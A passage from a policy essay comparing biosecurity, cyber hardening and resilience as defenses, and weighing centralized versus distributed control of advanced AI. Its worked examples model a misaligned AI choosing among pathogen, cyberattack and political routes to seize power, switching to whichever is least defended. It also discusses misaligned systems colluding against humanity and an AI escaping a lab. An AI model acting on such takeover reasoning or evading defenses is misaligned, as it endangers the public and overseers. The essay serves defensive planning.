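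That remedy works only if the agencies can still judge the AI systems independently. By the time the harm is obvious, they may rely on the same systems for their evidence, and businesses may no longer have people who could take over the work. Bernardi and colleagues warn more generally that even a brief failure to act in time may make some harms irreversible. Avoiding the harm therefore matters more here than remedying it, whereas the reverse is true in the case for storing food. Continuity of government could even give false comfort, since officials might remain in office after they had stopped making the decisions.

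### Taking more risk because of the protection

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when one feels protected. Denkenberger and colleagues considered it in both papers. For loss of industry, they set it at zero on average, because two effects might cancel out. Governments with a backup plan might do less to protect their power grids, but terrorists might not bother to attack a society that could recover.

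Researchers have used history to estimate how much moral hazard would reduce the benefit of resilient foods in a nuclear war. In the 1980s, predictions of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a full-scale war about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Arsenals then fell by about 20 percent before the Cold War ended, which reduced the damage a war would do by perhaps 10 percent. If a tenfold change in expected harm changed behavior so little, making nuclear winter survivable should also change it little. They calculated that moral hazard would cancel about 1 percent of the benefit, and used averages of 4 percent in one version of their model and 0.4 percent in the other. The estimate rests on a single episode, and they acknowledge that the Soviet Union's bankruptcy was part of the reason for the cuts.

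AI developers may respond more strongly, because some proposals would have them take resilience into account directly. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a model with some ability to carry out cyberattacks might be a lower priority in a country that is resilient to them. Bernardi and colleagues say one advantage of adaptation is that developers could release more models openly. Both ideas are reasonable if the protection is real, since people would benefit from using the models. But if resilience cuts the damage from each incident by 30 percent, a 43 percent increase in the number of incidents cancels the reduction. A country's resilience is also easy to overestimate without a baseline.

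The added risk may also fall under a different threat model from the protection. Suppose companies move faster because society seems ready for terrorists and cyberattacks, leaving less time for alignment research. In the example above, misalignment accounted for 60 percent of the total risk and preparation removed 7.6 percent of the total, so the whole benefit would be canceled if the faster pace raised misalignment risk by about 13 percent.

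## Comparing the three when the attacker can change its route

Air filters can protect people from a virus but not from a cyberattack on the power grid. An attacker who can use either weapon will pick the one that is less well defended against, so the value of a defense depends on what else the attacker could do. Terrorists, lone criminals and AI systems differ a lot in their alternatives, so the same defense can be several times more valuable against one than against another.

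### How switching changes the value of a defense

Suppose, for illustration, that a misaligned AI system has three routes to power. It has a 50 percent chance of succeeding by releasing a pathogen, a 40 percent chance by attacking computer systems, and a 30 percent chance by gaining political power through the trust of officials and the public. If the AI gets one attempt and takes the route most likely to succeed, the chance of a takeover is 50 percent.

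Biological defenses that cut the pathogen's chance of success from 50 to 10 percent lower the overall risk only to 40 percent, because the AI would attack computers instead. If hardening computers also cuts the chance of a successful cyberattack to 10 percent, the AI turns to politics and the risk falls to 30 percent.

The AI might need both the biological and the cyber route, perhaps because a pathogen would fail unless hospitals and laboratories went down too. If the two are independent, its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent, and the biological defenses alone cut that to 4 percent. A human attacker who knows only biology can't switch routes, so the same defenses lower that attacker's chance by the full amount, from 50 to 10 percent.

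If $p_i$ is the chance of success on route $i$, the two kinds of AI succeed with probability

$$P_{\text{any one route}}=\max_i p_i,\qquad P_{\text{all routes needed}}=\prod_i p_i$$

| Defenses in place | Person who knows only biology | AI that can choose any route | AI that needs biology and computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Biological | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Cyber | 50% | 50% | 5% |
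| Both | 10% | 30% | 1% |

Against the AI that can choose its route, the biological defenses remove 10 points by themselves. Cyber hardening removes none by itself, but another 10 once the biological defenses exist. With both in place, cutting the political route to 10 percent would remove another 20, though it too would remove none by itself. A funder who rated the three proposals separately would therefore reject two of them. If they cost the same, the whole package removes about 13 points per grant, compared with 10 for the biological defenses alone, but only if someone completes all three.

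The reverse is true of the AI that needs both routes. Biological defenses alone remove 16 points and cyber defenses alone 15, but together they remove only 19, because blocking one route leaves little risk for the other measure to remove. In that case, a funder should probably start with whichever route is cheaper to block.

Deterrence makes a complete set of defenses even more valuable. Suppose the AI has something to lose and attacks only if its chance of success is above 35 percent. It still attacks if there are only biological defenses, because its chance is 40 percent. Adding hardening cuts that chance to at most 30 percent, so the AI doesn't attack, and the risk of a successful attack falls from 40 percent to zero.

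Switching also lowers the earlier estimate of how much biosecurity reduces risk. In the example on dividing up risks, biosecurity cut misalignment risk by 10 percent, on the assumption that a fifth of that risk involved biological attacks and defenses halved this part. If the AI could switch to a cyber route four-fifths as promising, the defenses would cut this part by only a fifth, and misalignment risk by 4 percent. Biosecurity would then remove 11.4 percent of the total risk rather than 15, and its gap from the alignment project's 18 percent would grow from 3 points to 6.6.

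### Whether an AI needs one route or several

The argument over AI 2027 depends partly on which column of the table applies. According to Abram Demski's comment on Kokotajlo's post, Vitalik Buterin's reply grants the scenario everything up to its final steps, then criticizes the AI's biotechnology, hacking and persuasion tools one by one. Buterin's preconditions suggest that the AI needs several of these tools, since he expects biological defenses to hold unless the AI can also hack them or control what people believe.

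Demski thinks a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any that people could devise. On this view the list of routes is incomplete. If an unforeseen fourth route had a 45 percent chance of success, the biological defenses would lower the risk from 50 to 45 percent and hardening would lower it no further. But if the best unforeseen route had only a 20 percent chance, defending all three known routes would lower the risk from 50 to 20 percent.

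Kokotajlo suspects that events would be messier than his scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single biological strike, though he thinks humanity's position would still be grim. In a war, the AI might survive a failure and try again. If it could try all three routes in turn, and their outcomes were independent, its chance of success would be 79 percent without the biological defenses and 62 percent with them. That 17-point reduction is larger than the one against an AI with a single attempt, but far smaller than the 40-point reduction against the biologist.

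### What terrorists did after airports installed metal detectors

Economists who study terrorism have looked for this kind of switching in real attacks. Their best-known case is the metal detectors that airports in the US and elsewhere installed from January 1973. Over the next three years, aircraft hijackings fell sharply while kidnappings, sieges and other hostage-taking rose. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, call this attack transference and consider it the main drawback of defensive measures. The switch made sense because hostages on the ground could also bring ransoms, prisoner releases and publicity.

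Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analyzed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their method tracks several types of attack together, so it can detect when a fall in one accompanies a rise in another. They found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased other hostage-taking and assassinations. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, report that hijackings fell by just over 12 a quarter, while other hostage-taking rose by about four at first and just over five in the longer run.

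By that count, other hostage-taking replaced between a third and a little under half of the hijackings. But hijackings before 2001 seldom killed anyone, and terrorists moved to deadlier kinds of attack. An updated study found that the detectors raised the number of incidents with casualties by about nine a quarter in the short run and 12 in the long run. The economist William Landes had earlier missed these effects because he studied only American hijackings. He estimated that the detectors prevented more than 2.7 hijackings a quarter and were well worth their cost. A funder who measures a biological defense only by the biological attacks it prevents could make the same mistake.

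Other estimates suggest that terrorists replaced nearly every prevented hijacking with another kind of attack. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention practices, describes a review that pooled five studies of airport security. On average, security reduced hijackings by about 6 per period and increased other attacks by about 7, with no significant effect on the total. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* also reports that Enders found one-for-one substitution. Four of the five pooled studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so their results are not fully independent. The review found almost no high-quality evidence on any counterterrorism measure, according to a Public Safety Canada summary. The evidence for some switching seems good, but it is uncertain how much of the benefit switching cancels.

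Barriers also became less effective over time. Between 1978 and 1981 some hijackers got around the detectors with plastic guns or bottles of supposedly flammable liquid. After the US fortified its embassies, terrorists attacked the compounds less often but killed more diplomats outside them, and some used large truck bombs to get past the walls.

Attacks can also move between countries. Gaibulloev and Sandler report that tighter borders after September 11, 2001 shifted attacks from North America and Europe to the Middle East, Africa and Asia. They argue that governments spend too much on defenses of this kind, because each one ignores the harm it diverts to others. A funder concerned with catastrophe anywhere should subtract the attacks a national defense diverts abroad from those it prevents at home.

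Protecting one route can sometimes weaken another rather than divert attackers to it. Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors also reduced incidents involving diplomats. Something similar could happen with AI if better computer security protected the software that screens DNA orders. If hardening cut the cyber route to 10 percent and also lowered the biological route from 50 to 35 percent, it would reduce the risk from an AI free to choose its route by 15 points, whereas in the table it did not reduce that risk at all.

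### Which attackers are likely to switch

Ordinary criminals change their approach much less than the record of terrorism might suggest. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and street lighting. These contained 572 checks for whether crime had moved to another place, time, target or method. It had moved in 26 percent of them, and in 27 percent crime also fell among people or places the measure didn't cover. When crime did move, the resulting increase was usually smaller than the reduction.

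The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* explains that most offenders keep to places, targets and methods they know. For example, after banks tightened security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s, robberies there fell, with no sign that the robbers had moved to banks. Career criminals and people with a strong motive switch more often. The real rate of switching may be higher than the studies show, because offenders can move to another city or to crimes that victims rarely report, such as internet fraud.

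A lone attacker who has spent years learning virology probably resembles the cash machine robbers, so a funder can count most of the reduction in biological risk. A well-funded group can change routes more easily. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had about $3 million a year for chemical and biological weapons, according to Andrew Snyder-Beattie's interview with 80,000 Hours, and after its biological attacks failed, it released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Some routes were still too expensive for the cult, since some scientists estimate that making mirror bacteria would cost about $500 million, but states have more routes than any cult.

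AI may make human attackers more like the AI in the example. In Anthropic's tests, which Wiblin discussed with Richard Moulange, AI already helps biologists with weapons-relevant tasks. If models can also give a biologist a hacker's skills, blocking the biological route will stop fewer attacks than it does now.

A misaligned AI system with broad abilities and a settled aim of taking power would probably switch routes most readily. It might also be less predictable than the terrorists, whose second choice resembled their first. However, it can only avoid a defense that it knows about. If it did not know about the biological defenses, it would attack with a pathogen and have a 10 percent chance of success. Secrecy would therefore help once an AI had decided to attack, but it would weaken deterrence, which requires the AI to know that it would probably fail. Stockpiles of respirators for a whole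 country would be hard to hide in any case.

The route the AI takes also matters. If biological defenses push it to seek power through politics instead of with a pathogen, a takeover might kill far fewer people, even if the AI is about as likely to succeed. A funder who considers only the chance of a takeover will miss this benefit.

### The three candidates side by side

The table compares the measures on coverage, evasion, dependence on AI and speed. The entries are judgments based on the evidence for each candidate.

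| Question | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity hardening | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which threat models does it cover? | Misuse and misalignment if the weapon is a pathogen. Structural risk only if it leads to an outbreak | Misuse and misalignment if the attack goes through computers. Little clear effect on structural risk | Misuse and structural risk, because the cause often stops. Misalignment only if a takeover fails or people shut the AI down |
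| Can the attacker go around it? | Yes, by using another kind of weapon. Masks and filters are hard to avoid within biology, because an airborne pathogen has to reach the lungs | Yes, by using another kind of weapon, another software fault or a weaker target | Not easily by changing weapons, since survivors need food and power after any attack. An attacker who is still active can disrupt the recovery |
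| Does it depend on trustworthy AI? | Not for masks and filters, but probably for new drugs | Not for separate networks and manual controls, but yes for code that AI writes | Not for stored food and radios, but yes if officials rely on AI to direct the recovery |
| How long does it take? | About two and a half years for a crash program, by Snyder-Beattie's estimate | No end date, because software keeps changing and old controllers stay in use for decades | Equipment could be ready fairly soon, but plans lapse when officials leave |

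The second row covers switching within a route as well as between routes. An attacker could, for instance, get past a screening system that checks orders against known pathogens by designing a new one. *Perspective*, a paper on what biosecurity can learn from cybersecurity, argues that such lists can't cope with AI-designed pathogens and that defenders should plan for some attacks getting through. Masks hold up better than lists against this kind of switching. In computer networks, *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (2022) models an attacker and a defender who divide limited resources among targets. The attacker avoids well-protected targets and may look for new targets when the defender has plenty of resources. Hardening the largest power companies could therefore send some attackers to small clinics, which would be an improvement for a funder concerned with catastrophes.

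None of the three does much about the political route. Even if biosecurity and hardening worked as well as in the example, an AI free to choose its route could still take the political one, with its 30 percent chance of success. Work that makes an AI less likely to seek power applies to every route. A project that made the attempt a fifth less likely would lower the risk from 50 to 40 percent, the same reduction the biological defenses achieved by closing off four-fifths of the biological route.

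How long each measure takes also depends on which routes the AI can use. Tom Davidson argued in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that building physical infrastructure and an AI takeover both take years, so friendly AI systems six months behind the leading ones might still build defenses in time. Kokotajlo feared that the friendly systems would lose, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy they hadn't considered or undermine their defenses. Davidson's argument seems strongest where the AI has to build things, such as laboratories, factories or drones. It is weaker for cyberattacks and politics, where an AI may need little new equipment.

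The case for buying respirators early is therefore strongest against human attackers, who may have no other route. Against an AI that can switch routes, respirators bought early would still remove at most 10 points in the example until someone also hardened the computers.

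## Centralizing or distributing advanced AI: a choice with no robust option

Respirators offer some protection no matter who releases a pathogen, and buying too many only wastes money. There is no similarly safe choice about who should build and control the most advanced AI. Limiting control to a few people makes terrorists less likely to get hold of it but makes it easier for those few to seize power. Spreading control among many people has the opposite effects.

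Most proposals resemble one of three arrangements. With one project, only a single government or group of governments may train the most capable models. With a few regulated firms, the companies compete, keep their model weights secret and follow government rules on security and testing. With wide access, anyone can use advanced models, and some developers publish the weights.

### Which risks each arrangement raises

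Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several on racing, security and concentration of power. Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.

A single Western AI project would end the race among Western companies and leave more time for safety work. But regulation could slow the companies anyway, and companies sometimes compete on safety, for instance by looking for faults in one another's systems. A single project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling Western computing power might widen the American lead, and a bigger lead makes it easier to pause when systems become dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own computing power, and American leaders who had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it hard to pause.

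A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help with security, but it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought therefore expects centralization to help more against theft by terrorists than against theft by China.

The clearest difference is in concentration of power. Rival companies have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's abuses, and they have to sell their best systems to keep up. A single project would face neither pressure. Its leaders could also more easily give the AI secret loyalties to one person or group, because fewer outsiders could detect them. Forethought's very uncertain best guess is that one project would be worse because of the risk of a coup or a permanent dictatorship. Its researchers put the risk from misalignment below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates, so someone more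 worried about misalignment could reasonably disagree.

The table expresses these arguments as illustrative percentage chances of catastrophe. Seizure of power includes abuse by the people who control the models.

| Arrangement | Misuse by outsiders | Misalignment | Seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 1 | 10 | 8 | 19 |
| A few regulated firms | 3 | 11 | 3 | 17 |
| Wide access | 9 | 13 | 1 | 23 |

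No arrangement is best in every column. The regulated firms have the lowest total, but only narrowly. One project would be the better choice if competition among the firms raised misalignment risk from 11 to 14 points, or if strong checks cut the project's risk of a seizure of power from 8 points to 4. Similarly, Forethought's main conclusion is that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the choice between them. Forethought adds that the good versions of both depend on a competent government, so a country that can't regulate several companies well would probably run one project badly too.

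### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most far-reaching argument for central control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept the method secret for long or removed the materials, and some people would have destroyed cities.

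He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

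Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, which comes to over 8,000 people worldwide. Stopping all of them might take constant surveillance of everyone. He imagines a device worn around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors, and calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Surveillance wouldn't stop states that gain by striking first, so he thinks a general solution also needs strong global governance.

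He doesn't conclude that the world should build either. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology captured it, people might never be able to try an alternative. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

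For AI, Bostrom's argument supports restricting access to models that would make mass destruction nearly as easy as in his thought experiment. It gives much less support to allowing only one developer. Bostrom wants states to be able to stop individuals from causing mass destruction and to settle their most dangerous disputes with one another, and states could do both while several regulated companies developed AI.

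### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, whose dispute with *AI 2027* over biological defense came up earlier, prefers to make the world less vulnerable without putting anyone in charge of it. He set out the idea in his late 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, defines the position, d/acc, as "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". Supporters want to speed up protective technology in particular. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), a discussion between Buterin, Hanson and Eli Dourado, followed a day of talks on subjects including biological defense, computer security and decentralized AI.

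In passages that Kokotajlo quotes, Buterin objects that people who discuss Bostrom's hypothesis often assume that only a hegemon with universal surveillance could keep the world safe. He worries about the belief that building and aligning one dominant AI is the only way forward, and wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. Kokotajlo shares his worry about a single hegemon and agrees that hostility to open source is becoming riskier. But he points out that in the worse ending of AI 2027, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone.

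Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on a single project, concluded in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that if Buterin is right about defense, a world in which only one company solves alignment is much safer than it seems. He saw this as a reason to oppose merging everyone into one project.

A simple example shows how much depends on defense. Suppose each project has a 40 percent chance of building an aligned system.

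| Situation | Chance of a good outcome with one project | With three projects |
|---|---|---|
| Defense has the advantage, so one aligned system is enough | 40% | 78% |
| Attack has the advantage, so one misaligned system is too many | 40% | 6% |
| All projects succeed or fail together | 40% | 40% |

The first two rows assume that the projects succeed or fail independently. Davidson's conclusion follows from the first row. Kokotajlo thinks attack generally beats defense for AI-related technology, which suggests the second row applies. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that aligning a system would delay a company by more than that. The third row follows from Demski's point that companies train similar AIs on similar data.

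Several misaligned systems might also check one another, but Lukas Finnveden expects them to cooperate against humanity and split the resources. Another reader replied that one of them might prefer to side with humans for, say, 80 percent of all future resources instead of the third it would get by cooperating with the other systems. Thane Ruthenis answered that humans couldn't enforce such a deal or check that it was genuine. Funders shouldn't count on misaligned systems to check one another.

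Defenses against human misuse also weaken the case for one project. If they halved the numbers in the misuse column of the first table, one project would lose its four-point advantage over wide access, and both would total 18.5. A few regulated firms would still have the lowest total, at 15.5.

### Deterrence and a global halt

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, accept part of Buterin's reasoning. They think technology that favors defense should spread widely, but catastrophic technology that favors attack should not. They put AI's uses in biology and against critical infrastructure in the second group, because cures take longer to develop than pathogens and infrastructure operators are slow to install patches.

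*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against three existing approaches. Removing all restrictions on AI would arm terrorists. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the very capabilities that are supposed to trigger the pause, and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. A US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission has recommended, would be visible from space, and China would probably sabotage it instead of waiting to lose.

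Hendrycks and colleagues propose that several responsible states keep advanced AI and deter one another from trying to dominate. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival racing toward superintelligence could secretly degrade its training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. The states would also keep advanced chips and dangerous model weights away from terrorists.

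Their strategy combines targeted measures, although they describe it as robust. They propose deterrence against superweapons and runaway automated AI research, access restrictions against terrorists and rogue agents, and better forecasting and legal duties for AI agents against a gradual loss of human control. Each measure can make another threat worse. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), deterrence would probably slow AI progress without permanently stopping it, and could lead to military escalation.

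*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares four scenarios using ratings based on MIRI researchers' own judgment. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers consider loss of control the default result of building superintelligence soon.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in of a harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
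| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, roughly as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Choosing between a national project and light regulation presents the same difficulty as the first table. A national project carries a lower risk of misuse than light regulation but higher risks of war and lock-in.

The halt is rated at least as good as every alternative in every column, so it would seem to be the robust option if governments had already agreed on it and were enforcing it. The ratings assume that they have, and so leave out a disadvantage listed by MIRI's researchers, that a halt is "difficult to implement". If an attempt to negotiate a halt had a 20 percent chance of succeeding and otherwise left light regulation in place, a funder judging the attempt should give light regulation four times as much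 weight as the halt. The attempt could still be worthwhile if failing did little harm, but a funder would have to estimate probabilities to choose it.

### How 2026 changed the choice

Several 2026 events described in the cybersecurity section bear on this choice. Anthropic's limited early release of Mythos concentrated a powerful capability for defensive reasons. When the US government had the public version disabled, it took control of access without building its own project.

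Open-weight models weaken the case for centralization. They are so close behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks that keeping weights secret may not delay misuse for long. A single Western project would do little about this unless it also stopped developers elsewhere from publishing their models.

The intrusion at Hugging Face is evidence for both centralizing and distributing advanced AI. It began during a test inside a laboratory, so a ban on publishing weights would not have stopped it. More laboratories running such tests would mean more chances of an escape. But Hugging Face could investigate with an open-weight model and publish its findings without waiting for OpenAI. If one project had run all advanced AI, an outside company might have lacked the tools to investigate or the freedom to publish.

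### Hybrids

Some proposals try to keep the benefits of both arrangements. Forethought suggests a central project limited to training base models and testing their safety. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. Alternatively, several companies could keep training models but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. Governments could also limit the leading company's lead by requiring it to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

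These designs would reduce the risk of a power seizure, but Forethought doubts that they would do so as reliably as competition does. Companies lose customers if they stop selling good products, but a government can repeal the rules that constrain a central project. Forethought reports seeing no plan nearly strong enough to stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. A hybrid with several companies seems safer because the companies would still exist if the central body abused its authority.

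An international project would spread control of advanced AI among governments. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) studies this idea, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft treaty. Forethought calls the work unfinished and doesn't currently plan to continue it. But the project could become more powerful than the governments that founded it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI started improving very fast. *AI centralization and the one ring* is a deliberately one-sided warning about such projects, but it concedes that a single project might still be the best option, since safety standards may be harder to coordinate among many developers.

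### Waiting and keeping the choice reversible

A funder or government could put off the decision until it knows more. Suppose a single project and wide access are equally likely to turn out best, and the right choice has a value of 10 and the wrong one 0. Choosing now has an average value of 5. If waiting reduces the value of either outcome by 2, it is better than choosing now only if what people learn raises their chance of choosing correctly above 70 percent.

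Bostrom doubts that the world could act quickly enough if it waited. Fear of nuclear war throughout the Cold War produced only limited disarmament. He adds that building a reliable surveillance system would take years, while a newly discovered danger might leave only days or hours. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that such "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to switch it on. He also notes that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic.

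Full centralization and full distribution are both hard to undo. People who have concentrated power may refuse to give it up. Nobody can recall published weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe a dangerous model that becomes public as "irreversibly proliferated". Having a few regulated firms with secret weights is the most reversible arrangement, because a government can still merge the firms or let them publish their weights.

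Distributed development may not stay reversible for long. If ten developers each independently have a 5 percent chance of publishing a dangerous model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. A government that wants to keep the choice open therefore has to restrict every capable developer, including those in other countries, which requires much of the central control it was trying to avoid.

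The two mistakes also differ in how permanent they are. Better defenses can make a published model less dangerous over time, as long as nobody causes a catastrophe with it first. But a dictatorship with advanced AI could prevent the reforms that would end it. This is a reason to lean toward distribution when a model is moderately dangerous, but not when the model could help someone kill billions of people.

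### What would help either way

The most promising candidate for a robust measure is an "off switch", which MIRI's researchers define as the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. They want governments to build it before anyone agrees to use it. Building it would involve tracking specialized chips, monitoring what data centers do with them, and planning for emergencies such as an AI system escaping from its developer. MIRI wants the switch mainly to prevent loss of control, but its researchers argue that the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

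People who disagree about who should build advanced AI support similar ways of restraining it. Hendrycks and colleagues think verification and joint off switches would make deterrence more stable. Buterin, who is wary of central control, has suggested a temporary limit on industrial-scale AI computing, as Jaupi reports in *Vitalik Calls for "Soft Pause" on AI Development to Mitigate Risks*. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. When a critic called this naive without military enforcement, he agreed it would be daunting but said the same was true of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI.

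A switch also gives power to whoever controls it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making smuggled chips useless by requiring AI chips to receive regular cryptographic permission to keep working. Whoever issued the permissions could also shut down a competitor or a political opponent. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that a government could use an off switch for authoritarian ends, and propose a treaty with the same rules for everyone.

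It therefore matters how many parties must agree before the switch works. Suppose five governments hold keys and decide independently. Each has an 80 percent chance of agreeing to a halt in a real emergency and a 10 percent chance of supporting an abusive halt at other times.

| Keys needed | Halt happens in a real emergency | Enough holders support an abusive halt |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | Almost 100% | 41% |
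| Three of five | 94% | 1% |
| All five | 33% | Almost 0% |

Requiring three keys works well in both respects, but real governments wouldn't decide independently, and three allies could use the switch against the other two. Kokotajlo wants international coordination and would accept a single hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, which corresponds to the last row. However, states might join only if they have a veto, so the safest design on paper may be impossible to negotiate.

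Better security for model weights is another candidate, and Forethought lists research on it as good whether there is one project or several. But it conflicts with deterrence by sabotage. MIRI's researchers point out that this kind of deterrence needs security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival states watch and sabotage each other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very hard to hack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly recommend protecting weights from terrorists but not from the most capable states. A funder who pays for the strongest possible security therefore takes a side in the dispute about deterrence.

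Forethought's other example, reliable ways to prevent secret loyalties, has no such drawback. A single project needs them most, but competing companies need them too, as do governments that buy AI from either. The work may also help against misalignment, since a test that finds planted loyalties might also find unintended harmful goals.

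## Does favoring robust options evade the hard questions?

Every arrangement for building advanced AI is dangerous under some threat model, so anyone who chooses one has to decide which danger matters most. Funders can often avoid that decision. One who can't tell whether misalignment or misuse is the greater threat can pay for respirators, which help against both, and leave the question open. The worry is that this is much of the heuristic's appeal. As an argument, it goes like this:

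1. The best strategy depends on cruxes that nobody has settled, such as how hard alignment is, how fast AI will advance and whether defenses can keep up with attacks.
2. People who choose measures that work on every answer have little reason to settle these cruxes.
3. Most of the achievable benefit comes from finding the right answer and acting on it.
4. Favoring robust measures therefore costs more than it appears to, because the cost includes what people would have gained by finding out.

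AI safety researchers do disagree about the hard questions. Nanda, in *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, traces much of the variety in their research to different answers to four questions: how soon AGI will come, whether it will grow out of current methods, whether progress will be gradual or sudden, and how hard alignment will be. He wrote the draft as an intern at DeepMind and later abandoned it as out of date, but people still argue over all four questions. The other steps in the argument that favoring robust options evades these questions are weaker.

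### What the closest critics attack

Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, reviews about a dozen plans for making advanced AI safe. Soares, a researcher at MIRI, the institute that wants an off switch for AI, expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to generalize far beyond its training while its good behavior won't. He asks whether each plan deals with that moment. One plan, for example, would train AI systems to be truthful so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares objects that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, so the plan assumes the hard problem is already solved. He wrote most of the other side's lines himself and warns that he may have misrepresented people.

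Soares does not object to some people working around the problem. He endorses interpretability research (understanding what happens inside AI models) and alliances among AI companies, though he expects neither to be enough. But he thinks too much of the field works this way. He compares AI safety to a field of "contingency plans with no work going into a Plan A", or to pandemic experts who ignore the worst pandemics and urge people to eat better to strengthen their immune systems.

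The comparison with diet, which helps a little against almost any disease, best captures the objection to robustness, but it applies only to measures that do little in the worst case. A good respirator would help a great deal in a severe pandemic. Soares even recommends that people hoping for global AI agreements first practice on pandemic preparedness, because governments that can't cooperate on pandemics after COVID-19 are unlikely to cooperate on AI.

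In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) tries to explain why so few people work on the hard problems. He compares most of the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In his main example, Alice studies how to make an AI system reveal what it knows. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other and soon has results to show, so he stays and funders keep paying him, though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes human survival more likely. Wentworth also thinks researchers flinch when they meet a problem with no obvious starting point, and find reasons afterward for turning to an easier one.

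His evidence is mostly personal observation and invented characters, and he says he isn't trying to persuade people who doubt his diagnosis. He also concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. One reader replied that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is sensibly choosing tractable problems. Another thought people can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem.

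Robust measures may well benefit from the selection Wentworth describes, because a funder can count respirators but not progress on alignment. Targeted measures can benefit in the same way, since a company can easily report how often its chatbot refuses to discuss weapons. Some robust measures, such as protecting people against mirror bacteria, are also very hard. These two critics object to favoring easy work, which is not the same as favoring robust work.

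Some robust measures also help to settle the cruxes. Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. The explorers have a heat lamp that can safely melt the slime, which stands for progress in making AI safe, but only a weak flashlight for finding it, which stands for the ability to judge how dangerous a system is. Better tests of AI systems, like a better flashlight, help wherever the dangers turn out to be and also help to show where they are. Funding such tests therefore doesn't evade the hard questions.

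### What an answer would be worth

A funder can use numbers to check the claim that most of the benefit lies in finding the right answer. In the earlier example with three grants, the funder gave misalignment a probability of 0.7, misuse 0.2 and structural risk 0.1. The best bet, alignment research, had an expected value of 7.0, and the robust measure had 3.0.

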